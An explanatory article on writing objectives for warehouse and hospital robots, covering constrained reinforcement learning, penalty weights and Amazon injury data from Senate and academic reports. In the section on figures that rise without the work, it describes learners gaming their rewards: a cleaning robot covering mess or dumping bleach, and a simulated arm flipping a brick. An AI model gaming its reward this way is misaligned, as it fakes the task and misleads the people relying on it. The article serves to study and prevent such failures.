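# Specifying safe objectives for warehouse and service robots: constraints or a single reward

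## The robots, their tasks and the mathematics of an objective

Warehouse robots move goods and pick items. Service robots carry supplies or clean floors in hospitals, hotels and offices. Someone has to give each robot an objective, which states what it should achieve in a form that software can optimise. The objective may be a formula in a route planner or, in reinforcement learning, a score that an algorithm learns to raise through trial and error. It determines choices that a human worker would make by judgement, such as how fast to drive past a colleague and how many dropped parcels to accept in return for a faster line.

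Designers can use a single score that rewards productive work and subtracts points for collisions, dropped items and flat batteries. Alternatively, they can score only productive work and set separate limits on the unwanted events, as in constrained reinforcement learning. Some protections can also be built outside the learned software, for example in a controller that cuts the motors when a person comes too close.

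### The machines

A typical mobile warehouse robot is a low wheeled platform that drives under a set of shelves, lifts it and carries it to a workstation, where a person takes out the item. Amazon acquired this design when it bought the company Kiva in 2012; until then its workers had walked the aisles. Its later Hercules model lifts about 567 kilograms and is about 20 centimetres high, compared with 30 for the previous model, according to *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026) by the Chinese business outlet 虎嗅网. A heavier model, Titan, carries up to 1,134 kilograms, according to The Robot Report. Other mobile robots carry single packages or totes, which are plastic bins for storing and moving loose items. Many of these machines work in restricted areas, while Amazon's Proteus moves carts through space that staff also use, according to IBTimes UK's *Amazon Has Deployed Over One Million Robots*. This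 difference matters for the objective because a collision in a shared space can injure someone, whereas one in a restricted area damages stock and blocks an aisle.

Picking arms stay in one place and handle goods directly. Infobae's *Amazon superó el millón de robots en sus depósitos* (2026) describes four of Amazon's. Robin lifts single packages out of jumbled piles with eight suction cups. Cardinal packs parcels of up to 50 pounds into wheeled carts as densely as it can. Sparrow recognises individual products and tops up partly empty bins. Vulcan, the newest, needs force sensors because it reaches into crowded shelf compartments and pushes other items aside to get the right one. Picking arms typically fail by dropping an item, crushing it or missing it when they try to grasp it.

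The International Organization for Standardization defines a service robot as one that "performs useful tasks for humans or equipment" (quoted in International Federation of Robotics, 2026). A hospital delivery robot carries linen, meals, medicines or laboratory samples between departments. It rides lifts and shares corridors with beds, visitors and patients, some of whom cannot step aside. A floor-cleaning robot's output is instead measured by the area it covers in a night. It also has its own hazards, because it leaves the floor wet and its brushes and pumps draw on the same battery as its wheels. Hospitals and shops can rarely close a corridor to the public the way a warehouse fences off a robot field, so service robots routinely meet untrained people.

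Amazon announced its millionth robot in June 2025. Its fleet is spread over more than 300 facilities, and nearly all the robots transport things. In October 2026 Scott Dresser, a vice president of Amazon Robotics, said the company had only a few thousand arms that handle goods or packages directly, 虎嗅网 reports, though it expects to more than double its arms during 2026. Arms are also the less settled technology. Amazon presented Blue Jay, a system that coordinates several of them, in October 2025, but no longer used it in operations by February 2026, according to an update to Greenawalt's *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (2025). The International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) reports sales of almost 250,000 professional service robots across the industry in 2025. Transport and logistics robots made up 117,500 of these, or 47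 per cent, and cleaning robots ranked third. The counts come from 238 suppliers and the federation does not project them to the whole industry, so actual sales were presumably higher.

### The levels at which people write objectives

A warehouse uses several objectives at once, and different people write them. The division below is typical, though it varies between companies.

| Level | What the software decides | What it might maximise | Who usually sets the objective |
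|---|---|---|---|
| Building | Which orders, stations and robots get which work | Orders shipped on time | Site and operations managers |
| Fleet | Which route each robot takes, and which robot waits | Deliveries per hour | The team or supplier behind the fleet software |
| One mobile robot | Speed, steering, braking, when to charge | Trips completed | The manufacturer's navigation engineers, within limits from safety engineers |
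| One arm | Which item to grasp, where and how hard | Items placed correctly | Manipulation engineers, with handling rules from operations |

In a hospital, the facilities department fills the site manager's role and decides which deliveries come first, while the supplier normally determines how the robot drives.

Amazon has software at each level. Project Eluna works at the scale of the building and, as Greenawalt describes it, helps operators make decisions, so a person still makes the choice. DeepFleet coordinates the movement of the fleet. Amazon credits it with a 10 per cent improvement in travel time, but its announcement does not include the baseline for that figure. The figure also covers only the fleet's travel time, not the building's output. If the picking stations are the bottleneck, robots that arrive sooner will wait in a queue, and the building will ship no more than before.

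For the Robin arm, the objective is a successful grasp. Faced with a pile, the arm could first take the largest package, which offers the most surface for suction and clears the most space, or it could take the topmost. Amazon's engineers trained a model on records of real grasps to predict the chance that a given grasp would succeed, and used its predictions to choose. According to 虎嗅网, the learned strategy succeeded 93.73 per cent of the time, against 92.28 per cent for the conventional one.

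Vulcan's record in live operation shows how the levels interact. From January to March 2025, the arm succeeded in 4,690 of 5,157 attempted extractions, or 90.9 per cent. But about 19.4 per cent of requests failed at the planning stage and went to a person instead, and the shelf had to make an additional journey. If there were no other losses, the arm completed roughly 73 per cent of the requests it received. An engineering team that maximises success per attempt is working on the 90.9 per cent, which excludes the requests that failed at planning. Those requests show up in the fleet's figures as extra traffic.

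### State, action, policy, reward, return

The standard mathematical model for such problems is the Markov decision process. The definitions here follow *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026). One example is a mobile robot that carries totes from storage to a picking station.

The *state* $s$ is the situation at a given moment, including the robot's position, speed, load and battery charge, the positions of nearby robots and people, and the totes still waiting. An *action* $a$ is something the robot can do next, such as brake, turn, set down a tote or head for the charger. The transition probability $P(s'|s,a)$ is the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The outcome is uncertain because wheels slip and people walk out from behind racks. The model assumes that the state holds everything relevant to what happens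 next, so the designer has to identify and include all of it. For example, a policy can't respond to battery charge if the state omits it.

The *policy* $\pi$, often a neural network, is the rule the robot uses to choose its next action. It gives the probability $\pi(a|s)$ that the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$. The *reward* $r(s,a)$ is the number the robot receives for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total. For example, the reward can be 1 each time the robot delivers a tote and 0 otherwise.

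A robot acts thousands of times in a shift, so the designer needs one number for the whole run. That is the *return*, the expected total of all rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

$$J_r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\,r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \cdots\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is short for $r(s_t,a_t)$, the reward at time step $t$, and $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ means the average over many runs under policy $\pi$. The *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less a reward counts for each time step it is delayed.

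The discount factor $\gamma$ determines how much later deliveries count. Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that one step lasts one second. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a tote that arrives in one minute counts as 0.55 of a tote, and one that arrives in two minutes as 0.30. At $\gamma = 0.999$, the same totes count as 0.94 and 0.89. If a battery will run flat in an hour, the deliveries this would prevent are 3,600 steps away. They count for almost nothing at 0.99, and for under 3 per cent of their undiscounted value even at 0.999. A policy trained with either setting therefore gains very little by recharging early, although the designers never decided that flat batteries were acceptable.

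### Costs, limits and the constrained problem

A *cost* is a separate number that counts something unwanted. It has the same form as a reward, $c_i(s,a)$, where the index $i$ distinguishes one unwanted thing from another, and it adds up in the same way:

$$J_{c_i}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\,c_{i,0} + \gamma c_{i,1} + \gamma^2 c_{i,2} + \cdots\right]$$

In this sum $c_{i,t}$ is the amount of cost $i$ at time step $t$. A *limit* $d_i$ is the largest value of that total that the designer will accept. With costs and limits added, the model becomes a *constrained Markov decision process*, or CMDP, and the problem reads:

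$$\max_\pi\; J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{c_i}(\pi) \le d_i \;\text{ for each cost } i$$

| Symbol | Meaning on the warehouse floor |
|---|---|
| $\pi$ | The rule that turns the robot's situation into its next move |
| $J_r(\pi)$ | Totes delivered under that rule, discounted and averaged over many runs |
| $c_1$ | 1 whenever the robot touches a rack, a person or another robot, otherwise 0 |
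| $c_2$ | 1 whenever it drops an item, otherwise 0 |
| $c_3$ | 1 for every second it spends below a reserve of battery charge, otherwise 0 |
| $J_{c_i}(\pi)$ | The total of one such cost, discounted and averaged in the same way |
| $d_i$ | The most of it that the site will accept |

"Subject to" means that a policy that exceeds even one limit is ruled out, however many totes it delivers. The remaining policies are called feasible, and the robot should run whichever of them has the highest return. Kushwaha and colleagues assume that at least one feasible policy exists. This needs checking on a real floor, since a site can easily ask for a contact rate that no driving rule achieves at the speed its contracts require.

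Because costs are discounted too, $d_i$ is hard to interpret. If a site will accept two contacts per 1,000 operating hours, then with one-second steps and $\gamma = 0.999$, that steady rate gives a discounted total of about 0.00056, which is the value that must be entered in the software. A manager who saw 0.00056 in a configuration file could not tell whether it was strict or lax.

The word "expected" also means that the constraint applies to an average. Suppose an engineer can choose between two driving rules (the numbers are again invented). The brisk rule delivers 60 totes an hour with 3 contacts per 1,000 hours, and the gentle rule delivers 50 with 1 contact. The limit is 2 contacts, so only the gentle rule is feasible. But a third rule, which tosses a coin at the start of each shift and drives briskly on heads and gently on tails, averages 55 totes and 2 contacts. It meets the limit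 and delivers more than the gentle rule, even though the robot's contact rate is above the limit on half of its shifts. Eitan Altman's 1999 work, which the survey treats as the foundation of the subject, established that the best policy in a CMDP may have to randomise in this way.

Limiting an average is fine for some requirements, such as keeping dropped parcels rare, where it doesn't matter if the drops cluster on one day. For others it is wrong. Kushwaha and colleagues list a stricter kind of constraint, the instantaneous constraint, under which $c(s_t,a_t) \le d$ must hold at every step. Their robotics example is the turning force in an arm's joints, where exceeding the maximum once can irreversibly damage the hardware. They say that such constraints are hard for a learning algorithm to satisfy, and that engineers often enforce them with an external mechanism, such as a safety filter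 that checks each proposed action and replaces dangerous ones.

### Where safety can enter

Each unwanted event on the floor can therefore go into one of three places. The simplest is the reward itself:

$$r_\lambda(s,a) = r(s,a) - \sum_i \lambda_i\, c_i(s,a)$$

Here $\lambda_i$ is a penalty weight, the number of totes that one unit of cost $i$ is worth. The designer fixes it before training, and the policy is then trained to maximise a single number. Of the two driving rules above, the brisk one scores higher if the weight is below 5,000 totes per contact, and the gentle one scores higher if it is above. A designer who picks 4,000 therefore gets the brisk rule, with three contacts per 1,000 hours, and may discover this only from the incident log.

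With a separate constraint, the designer states how many contacts are acceptable and the training procedure sets the weight, raising $\lambda_i$ while the policy is over the limit and lowering it while the policy is under. For any fixed set of weights, the constrained problem becomes the penalised one, but a person now has to supply a limit instead of a weight. A safety manager can usually justify a limit on contacts per thousand hours, but has no obvious way to justify how many totes a contact should count for.

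The remaining place for a safety limit is outside the policy, in a control that training cannot alter. Such a control also covers the training period. Kushwaha and colleagues define the goal of the field as meeting safety constraints during training as well as in deployment, but the formula for the constrained problem describes only the final policy. A robot that is still learning on a live floor may break every limit on its way to a feasible policy, unless something other than the policy stops it.

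The designer has to decide whether to handle each safety requirement as a penalty inside one reward, as a constraint with its own limit, or as a control that the learner cannot change. The choice can differ between requirements, such as avoiding damage to cartons, keeping the battery charged and not hitting people in the aisle.

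## What goes wrong when one productivity figure is maximised

An objective may contain none of these protections and only count totes delivered, items picked or square metres cleaned. Someone then asks a robot, or a shift of people, to make that count as high as possible.

The possible failures are easier to sort once the site's real wishes are on paper. Let $r^*$ be the useful work a policy actually does, and $w_i$ the true damage from one unit of cost $i$, measured in the same units as the work. The true value of a policy is then

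$$U(\pi) = J_{r^*}(\pi) - \sum_i w_i\, J_{c_i}(\pi)$$

Training on a penalised reward instead maximises $J_r(\pi) - \sum_i \lambda_i J_{c_i}(\pi)$, where $r$ is whatever the designer managed to measure. The two can come apart in four ways:

- The objective leaves out a harm ($\lambda_i = 0$ although $w_i$ is positive).
- The objective includes the harm but gives it too small a weight ($\lambda_i < w_i$).
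- The measured reward $r$ can rise while the real work $r^*$ does not.
- The robot or station raises its own figure by pushing work or strain onto another station or a person. Its objective may be complete for the machine it covers and still cause this.

The best-documented failures concern targets that managers set for people who work alongside robots, and they apply to learning algorithms only by analogy. Researchers have observed simulated learners exploiting their rewards, but there is almost no public record for learned robots in working warehouses and hospitals. One reason may be that few researchers have to write a reward. Roy (2024), in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, points out that most research reports results on established benchmarks, where the reward is already defined. Companies have to write their own rewards, but they have little incentive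 to publish the ones that failed.

### Harms that the figure leaves out

Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues described this failure in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), using an imaginary cleaning robot. The robot is rewarded for moving a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in the way. If the quickest route goes through the vase, the robot knocks it over. It is working as designed, because its reward gives breakages zero weight, so saving even a tenth of a second outweighs breaking any number of vases. A designer who thinks of the vase can add a penalty for breaking it, but a real room contains many other things that can break. Simulated robots trained on reward alone behave similarly in Safety Gym, a set of navigation tasks, where they often come into contact with hazards.

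An Amazon trial left out a harm to people in much the same way. It appears in *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the US Senate's health and labour committee (HELP) under Senator Bernie Sanders, written after an 18-month investigation. Around 2021, an Amazon team called Project Elderwand studied people who pick items from shelves that mobile robots bring them. To protect pickers' lower backs, the team set a limit of 1,940 picks in a ten-hour shift, or about 216 an hour excluding breaks. The average picker was making 2,398 picks per shift. The team proposed software that would stop assigning work to anyone going too fast until that person had rested.

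Amazon approved a small preliminary trial. In its plan, the team said it would judge the trial by disruption to operations and any negative effect on workers or customers. It conceded that the sample was too small to show an effect on musculoskeletal disorders, the injuries to muscles, nerves and tendons that repetitive work causes. Such a trial can measure how many picks are lost because of the limit, but not how many injuries the limit prevents. Amazon never introduced the limit and says the trial showed that it was ineffective. However, a company witness said, in testimony that Amazon's lawyers cited to the Committee, that the software had been unable to enforce the limit. If so, the trial did not test the limit itself.

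The benefit was uncertain as well. Elderwand estimated that the limit would cut the risk of these disorders by 19.1 per cent. That is also the share of picks the average worker would have given up, so Elderwand may have assumed that risk falls in proportion to picks. The team also estimated that injury risk rises by 0.7 to 0.9 per cent for every additional 100 picks, which would make the reduction only 3 to 4 per cent. The two estimates may refer to different injuries.

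### Harms with too small a weight

Even a moderate error in a weight can have a large effect. Suppose that a robot's deliveries rise in proportion to its speed $v$, and that the harm it does rises in proportion to $v^2$, as the energy of an impact does. The true value per hour is $av - wbv^2$, where $a$ and $b$ are constants and $w$ is the correct weight on harm, so the best speed is $a/(2wb)$. A designer who sets the weight at half of $w$ gets a robot that drives twice as fast and does four times the harm. At that speed, the harm cancels the entire value of the deliveries.

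Rare events make the correct weight for a collision penalty hard to estimate. In July 2021, three robots collided on the storage grid of the online grocer Ocado's warehouse in Erith, south-east London, and Ocado said the collision caused a fire. An engineer who set the penalty from the repair bills for ordinary bumps would have left out the most expensive outcome. However, the fire can't be counted as a reward failure without evidence that the robots' objective played a part in the collision.

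Amazon's managers had an estimate of the harm. Injury rates in its warehouses fell 40 per cent below 2019 levels early in the Covid-19 pandemic, and a team called Project Soteria investigated why. According to the Senate HELP Committee, the team analysed more than 4 million data points on about 423,000 employees over 28 weeks and considered 42 possible explanations. It found that injury risk rose with the pace of work. In some facilities, a worker's risk doubled after a first written warning for slowness. Amazon had paused those warnings in March 2020, and the team recommended continuing the pause.

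Senior leaders refused. According to the team's August 2020 report, they wanted ways to reduce injuries "without negatively impacting rate/productivity". That rule gives injuries zero weight whenever reducing them would lower output. Amazon did soften the warnings for a time. When it reinstated them in October 2020, it sent them to the slowest 3 per cent of workers instead of the slowest 5 per cent, but it later returned to 5 per cent.

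The Soteria team then looked for the highest pick rate that would keep the likelihood of injury below a threshold, which is in effect a constrained problem. It concluded that pickers in robotic warehouses could go from 282 items an hour to 341 with no more injuries, if Amazon also made seven other changes. These included full staffing, over 600 per cent more unpaid time off and many more written warnings, which is odd given the earlier finding. The Committee saw no evidence that Amazon adopted the plan. Elderwand set a limit of 216 for the same job, based on the load on the spine. Soteria's rate was more than 50 per cent higher, and its threshold only held injuries at their existing level. A constraint therefore does not guarantee a safe pace if its limit is based on what the site already tolerates.

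Safety and output did not always conflict. In a 2021 pilot at one Washington warehouse, pickers spent at least a quarter of each shift on a different job, and musculoskeletal disorders fell by 50 per cent. The average rate dropped from 300 picks an hour to 260 at first, so an evaluation in the first weeks would have shown a loss of output, but by the end of the pilot the rate was higher than at the start.

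### Figures that can rise without the work

Amodei and his co-authors also imagined a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess. It could clean, but it could also switch off its camera or cover the mess with something opaque. In a second thought experiment, a building measures cleaning by the amount of bleach used, so the robot could earn its reward by pouring bleach down the drain.

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), Ivaylo Popov and colleagues at DeepMind trained a simulated robot arm to stack one Lego brick on another. One version of the reward depended on the height of the brick's underside, which rises when the brick is lifted. The arm learned to flip the brick over, which raised the underside without lifting the brick. The designers could easily miss this because a person watching the task would treat lifting the brick and raising its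 underside as the same thing. A warehouse arm rewarded for each barcode scan could, in principle, collect the reward twice by passing the same item under the scanner again.

Safety figures can go wrong in the same way, which matters to anyone who plans to use an injury count as a constraint. US employers must record a work injury if, for example, it needs treatment beyond first aid. The Committee alleges that Amazon's on-site first-aid centres treated workers in house and delayed sending them to doctors, which would lower the recorded count without preventing any injuries. Amazon denies this, saying that employees may seek outside care whenever they wish and that federal inspectors found only small clerical errors in its record-keeping. In *Pain Points* (2023), a survey by the Center for Urban Economic Development that doesn't rely on the company's records, 41 per cent of 1,484 Amazon warehouse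 workers said they had been injured while working there. This isn't a rate per year, so it can't be used to check the official rate.

The lost-time rate, which counts only injuries that make someone miss at least a day of work, is especially easy to lower. If a manager moves an injured picker to lighter duties, the injury no longer counts. Amazon reports that its US lost-time rate fell by 75 per cent between 2019 and 2023, while its rate of all recordable injuries fell by 28 per cent. Injuries may have become milder, or more injured people may have stayed at work on lighter duties. The Nation (2024) reported that Amazon had 5.1 light-duty injuries per 100 employees, against 1.6 at other companies' warehouses. An Amazon representative called the reporting categories "subjective" and said competitors use different codes.

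### Local figures that push the load elsewhere

Amazon's Vulcan arm hands some picks over to people, and its success rate per attempt leaves these out. A more serious transfer of work to people can happen at the stations where mobile robots bring shelves to pickers. The robots save the picker a long walk, but they also remove the natural pauses between picks because the next shelf arrives automatically, as Spider's Web's *W Amazonie pracuje już milion robotów i 1,6 mln ludzi. Na razie* describes. Raising the fleet's deliveries per hour can therefore make the picker repeat the same movements more often.

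*Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, 2025) compared injuries at Amazon's robotic and conventional fulfilment centres. Some of the data came from records that, according to IBTimes UK, covered more than 150 warehouses from 2016 to 2019. The robotic sites had 40 per cent fewer severe injuries, defined as those that made the employee miss work, such as broken bones and bad falls. But they had 77 per cent more non-severe injuries. These were mostly sprains, strains and repetitive-motion problems, after which people often moved to lighter duties.

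These percentages imply more injuries overall at a robotic site only if non-severe injuries make up more than about a third of the total at a conventional one. A company that tracked only lost-time injuries would see a clear success. Judging whether the robots made the work safer on balance requires deciding how to weigh non-severe injuries, such as strained shoulders, against severe ones, such as broken legs.

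The researchers attribute the rise in non-severe injuries at least partly to a faster pace of work. George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025) reports that the increase was especially sharp in busy periods such as the winter holidays and Prime Day, Amazon's summer sale. The robots are there all year, so a peak at those times suggests that workload is a cause, although busy periods also bring in inexperienced temporary staff. The researchers also analysed thousands of online posts by Amazon workers. People at robotic sites called the work less exhausting, but some said they were expected to pick items at two to three times the rate required at conventional sites. Nobody verified the posts, and workers who write about their jobs online may not be typical.

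The study shows an association between robotic sites and injuries. Amazon chose which buildings to equip with robots, and these may differ from the others in the goods they handle or in how they are managed. The results cannot be attributed to any particular robot, and they do not describe the network in 2026. If the main data end in 2019, they predate the Robin arm, which Amazon began testing in 2021, and everything that came after it. The published results also do not identify the objective that the fleet software was maximising. They match the pattern one would expect from maximising a local throughput figure, but they do not prove that this caused it.

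Earlier comparisons found higher injury rates at robotic sites. Reveal, a publication of the Center for Investigative Reporting, analysed internal records from more than 150 Amazon warehouses and found injury rates 50 per cent higher at those with robots, according to Tech Brew's *Injury rates were reportedly 50% higher at Amazon’s robotic warehouses* (2020). Reveal and the academic study covered a similar number of warehouses, so they may share some data, in which case they are not independent evidence. The Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of labour unions, found 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers at robotic sites in 2019, more than 54 per cent above the rate at non-robotic ones, as OnLabor's *Amazon’s approach to robotics is seriously injuring warehouse workers* reports. This does not necessarily contradict the 40 per cent fall in severe injuries, because the coalition's "serious"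 injuries include those that put a worker on light duty, which the academic study counts as non-severe.

### The dispute over Amazon's injury rates

Amazon disputes that its pace of work is dangerous. It mainly argues that if speed caused injuries, its injury rates would have risen as deliveries became faster, but they have fallen. It credits the faster deliveries to storing goods closer to customers and cutting the steps in between, not to people working harder. That is reasonable for the network as a whole, since a parcel can arrive sooner without anyone picking faster, but it does not show whether injuries rise at a station where the shelves do arrive faster.

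The Senate HELP Committee calculated Amazon's injury rates from the company's reports to the federal workplace-safety regulator and compared them with the official averages for large warehouses.

| Year | Amazon's US warehouses: recordable injuries per 100 full-time workers | All US warehouses with 1,000 or more employees |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9.01 | 5.8 |
| 2020 | 6.59 | 5.5 |
| 2021 | 7.64 | 6.7 |
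| 2022 | 6.97 | 6.8 |
| 2023 | 6.54 | 5.4 |

Nearly all of Amazon's improvement came between 2019 and 2020, and the rate in 2023 was almost the same as in 2020. Starting from 2019 also makes the improvement look larger, because the rate that year was 24 per cent higher than in 2017. From 2017 to 2023, the rate fell by about 10 per cent.

Amazon prefers to compare itself with large warehouses because the buildings in its comparison average 1,400 employees. The Committee objects that only 40 per cent of Amazon's warehouses have 1,000 or more employees. Amazon also owned 168 of the country's 255 warehouses of that size in 2023 and employed nearly 80 per cent of their workers, so the benchmark consists largely of Amazon's own warehouses. The Committee found that Amazon's rate was nearly double that of warehouses run by other companies in each year from 2017 to 2023. Amazon replies that the 2023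 rate in its courier and express delivery business was 6.3, below an industry average of 9.7.

The Strategic Organizing Center's *Failure to Deliver* (2025) put Amazon's serious injury rate in 2024 at nearly twice that of its warehouse peers, and its overall injury rate at more than 80 per cent above the company's own goal for 2025. According to IBTimes UK, Amazon reports that its worldwide recordable incident rate fell by 43 per cent between 2019 and 2025, and its lost-time incident rate by 70 per cent. The Center campaigns for unions and Amazon is defending its reputation, but the larger problem for a robot designer is that neither set of figures separates robotic sites from conventional ones.

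In 2022, Amazon's Soteria team proposed "pod gapping", a 10-to-15-second pause before a robot brings the next shelf to a worker. A controller that maximises shelves delivered per hour would never choose such a pause while work was waiting. Amazon asked a second internal team, Core AI, to check Soteria's analysis, and it found no statistically significant causal link from speed to injury. In its data, people who averaged 250 items an hour had about half the injury rate of those who averaged 100. Core AI suggested that some workers are intrinsically both slower and more likely to get hurt.

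Core AI acknowledged serious limits to this result. It compared speed and injury on the same day and could not follow individuals over time, so someone who slowed down because of an existing injury would look like a slow worker who then got hurt. It also had no data on the rates that managers demanded, and accepted that people with high targets might rush and injure themselves. Soteria's result was also uncertain because the pandemic changed much more than the warnings and the time off, and a Core AI economist testified that Soteria had not controlled for confounding factors. The Committee did not have either team's underlying data, so it could not check their results.

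Amazon also points to a case in Washington state, where the labour regulator had cited it for ergonomic hazards. After six weeks of testimony, a judge vacated the citations and ruled that the regulator had not established that the pace of work was hazardous. The decision survived an appeal, but it does not show that the pace was safe. In December 2024 Amazon settled separate ergonomic cases with the US Department of Labor and agreed to stronger protections at the sites covered. The settlement did not determine whether Amazon was liable or attribute the hazards to robots.

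A trial of pod gapping could have produced better evidence than either internal analysis, because Amazon could have changed the robots' pace deliberately and counted the injuries that followed. Core AI recommended against the trial, and Amazon did not run it.

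## Sorting requirements into goals, constraints and prohibitions

Before anyone trains a policy, a site can decide what kind of requirement each harm calls for. The designer lists the harms and who bears them, finds a signal for each, and asks how that signal could look good while the harm continues. The designer then makes each item a goal to maximise, a constraint, a penalty in the reward, or a prohibition, which something outside the learned policy enforces at every moment.

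### Harms and signals

EU law already requires manufacturers to produce part of this list. Under Annex III of the Machinery Regulation (EUR-Lex), a manufacturer must state what the machine is for and how people might foreseeably misuse it. The manufacturer must then identify the hazards, estimate how severe and how likely each injury is, and decide whether to reduce the risk. The assessment must cover risks from machines that work together as one system, which a team that studies a single robot would miss, and hazards that could arise later as a learning machine's behaviour changes.

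The designer's list is longer than the legal one because it also includes crushed cartons and late deliveries. It should name who bears each harm, since the person who writes the objective often doesn't. A fleet engineer may never see the picker whose shoulder hurts by the end of the week. Pickers, cleaners and nurses can usually add harms that the operations manager hasn't noticed.

Each harm then needs a signal, a number that the robot or the building's sensors can measure often enough to train on. Injuries are too rare to provide one, and a strain may appear weeks after the work that caused it. The designer therefore has to measure something that happens before the injury, such as how many shelves a picker receives without a pause.

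Designers can find a signal's weakness by looking for the easiest way to make it perfect without reducing the harm. If a robot counts contacts using only a bumper on its front, a policy that reverses into racks will score zero. One way to catch this is to check the count against a second signal that comes from another source and isn't used in training. For example, maintenance staff could count fresh scrapes on the racks each month. If the bumper count falls and the number of fresh scrapes doesn't, the bumper count is no longer a good measure of collisions.

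### Tests for the role

It is safer to test for prohibitions first, because the usual test for a goal, whether more is always better, would also classify reducing injuries as a goal. A designer who started with that test would end up trading injuries against the number of totes moved.

A harm is a candidate for a prohibition if a single occurrence would be unacceptable, whatever the output, but a device must also be able to detect it in time to prevent it. A robot collision with a person meets both conditions, because a scanner can detect the person and a controller can brake. A strained shoulder meets only the first, because it builds up over thousands of picks and there is no moment when a controller could step in. The designer has to constrain the pace of work instead.

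A requirement should be treated as a constraint if there is a level beyond which improvement hardly matters. Ray, Achiam and Amodei argue in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that safety requirements generally have such a saturation point, which is why they prefer constraints. Battery charge is a good example, since a robot that always keeps enough charge to reach the charger gains little from keeping more. Back strain fits the test poorly because every reduction helps someone. A limit on pace may still be the best tool available, but the site should keep trying to tighten it. Amazon's Soteria team set its threshold at the existing level of injuries, which is not a saturation point.

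A requirement is a goal if more is always better. Fewer requirements pass this test than one might expect. More deliveries per hour stop being useful once the picking stations are full, so a fleet controller might do better to minimise travel, subject to the constraint that each station gets a steady supply.

If money can make up for a harm, a penalty in the reward may be enough, provided that the person harmed receives the money and someone knows the amount. A refund makes up for a crushed box of cereal, but not for a lost blood sample, because the patient has to give another one and wait longer for a diagnosis. Whether to treat "do not drop the load" as a goal, a constraint or a prohibition therefore depends on what the robot is carrying.

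A refund has no target rate, so the designer can take its weight from the accounts. Weights work much less well when the designer wants a target rate and has to guess the weight that produces it. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, tried this with a simulated video-game character. The character had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90 per cent of the time, staying off lava 99 per cent of the time and having energy left 99 per cent of the time. They tried seven penalty weights for each requirement, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward. With the marker requirement alone, every weight met the requirement and many gave good performance. With the lava requirement added, 2 of the 49 combinations met both requirements and performed well. With all three requirements, none of the 343 combinations did. A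 finer search might have found one, but each combination needed its own training run.

### Two worked examples

The tables below illustrate the procedure for an imaginary warehouse and an imaginary hospital. Another site could reasonably choose differently in several rows.

For a robot that carries totes to picking stations:

| Harm or aim | Signal | Known weakness of the signal | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
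| Customers get their orders on time | Totes delivered that a station can use at once | Rises if the robot takes the nearest totes first and leaves the urgent ones | Goal |
| The robot hits a person | A scanner detects someone within the robot's stopping distance | A low scanner can miss a hand or an overhanging load | Prohibition |
| The robot bumps a rack or another robot | Contacts per 1,000 operating hours | A front bumper misses contacts at the rear | Constraint |
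| The robot drops a tote | Sudden loss of weight on the platform | Misses an item that breaks inside the tote | Constraint, or a prohibition where the tote could hit someone |
| A flat battery leaves the robot blocking an aisle | Time spent below a reserve of charge | The charge estimate drifts as the battery ages | Constraint |
| The picker strains a shoulder or wrist | Shelves or totes presented per hour without a pause | Takes no account of heavy items or awkward reaches | Constraint on the fleet software |
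| Packaging gets scuffed | Refunds paid | Many customers never complain | Price |

For a hospital robot that delivers supplies or cleans floors:

| Harm or aim | Signal | Known weakness of the signal | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wards have clean floors | Square metres covered per night | Counts floor the robot passed over with a dirty brush | Goal |
| An urgent medicine arrives late | Share of urgent deliveries within the agreed time | The clock may start when the robot leaves, not when the nurse asks | Constraint |
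| The robot hits a patient or visitor | A sensor detects someone within the robot's stopping distance | Can miss a crutch, a drip line or a trailing blanket | Prohibition |
| The wrong person takes a medicine | Staff badge checked before the drawer opens | Someone may have borrowed the badge | Prohibition |
| Someone slips on a wet floor | Water put down minus water recovered | A total for the night can hide one large puddle | Constraint, plus a prohibition on washing corridors that are open to the public |
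| The robot blocks a bed in a corridor | Time spent stationary in marked areas | A bed parked outside the marked area makes the map wrong | Constraint |
| Brushes and detergent wear out or run low | Purchase cost | Falls if the robot uses too little detergent | Price |

A blocked bed could delay a patient in an emergency, but a prohibition on blocking beds could conflict with the requirement that the robot stop when someone steps in front of it. This may happen in a marked area, and then no action satisfies both rules. Annex III settles this particular conflict in favor of stopping, because nothing may prevent a machine from stopping once it has received the command. The hospital can limit how often robots block the corridor and give staff a way to move a stopped robot, but it can't promise that no robot will ever stop there.

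### What the law and standards already fix

Designers can't always choose which role a requirement plays. Standards are normally voluntary, but in the EU a product that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers, so most suppliers treat the relevant standards as a minimum.

| Document | Machines covered | Edition or date |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 3691-4 | Driverless industrial trucks, including many mobile warehouse robots | Second edition, June 2023 |
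| ISO 10218, parts 1 and 2 | Industrial robots, such as picking arms, and the cells they work in | 2025 |
| ISO 13482 | Personal care robots | 2014, with a revision for service robots drafted since |
| Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 | Machinery placed on the EU market | Applies from 20 January 2027 |

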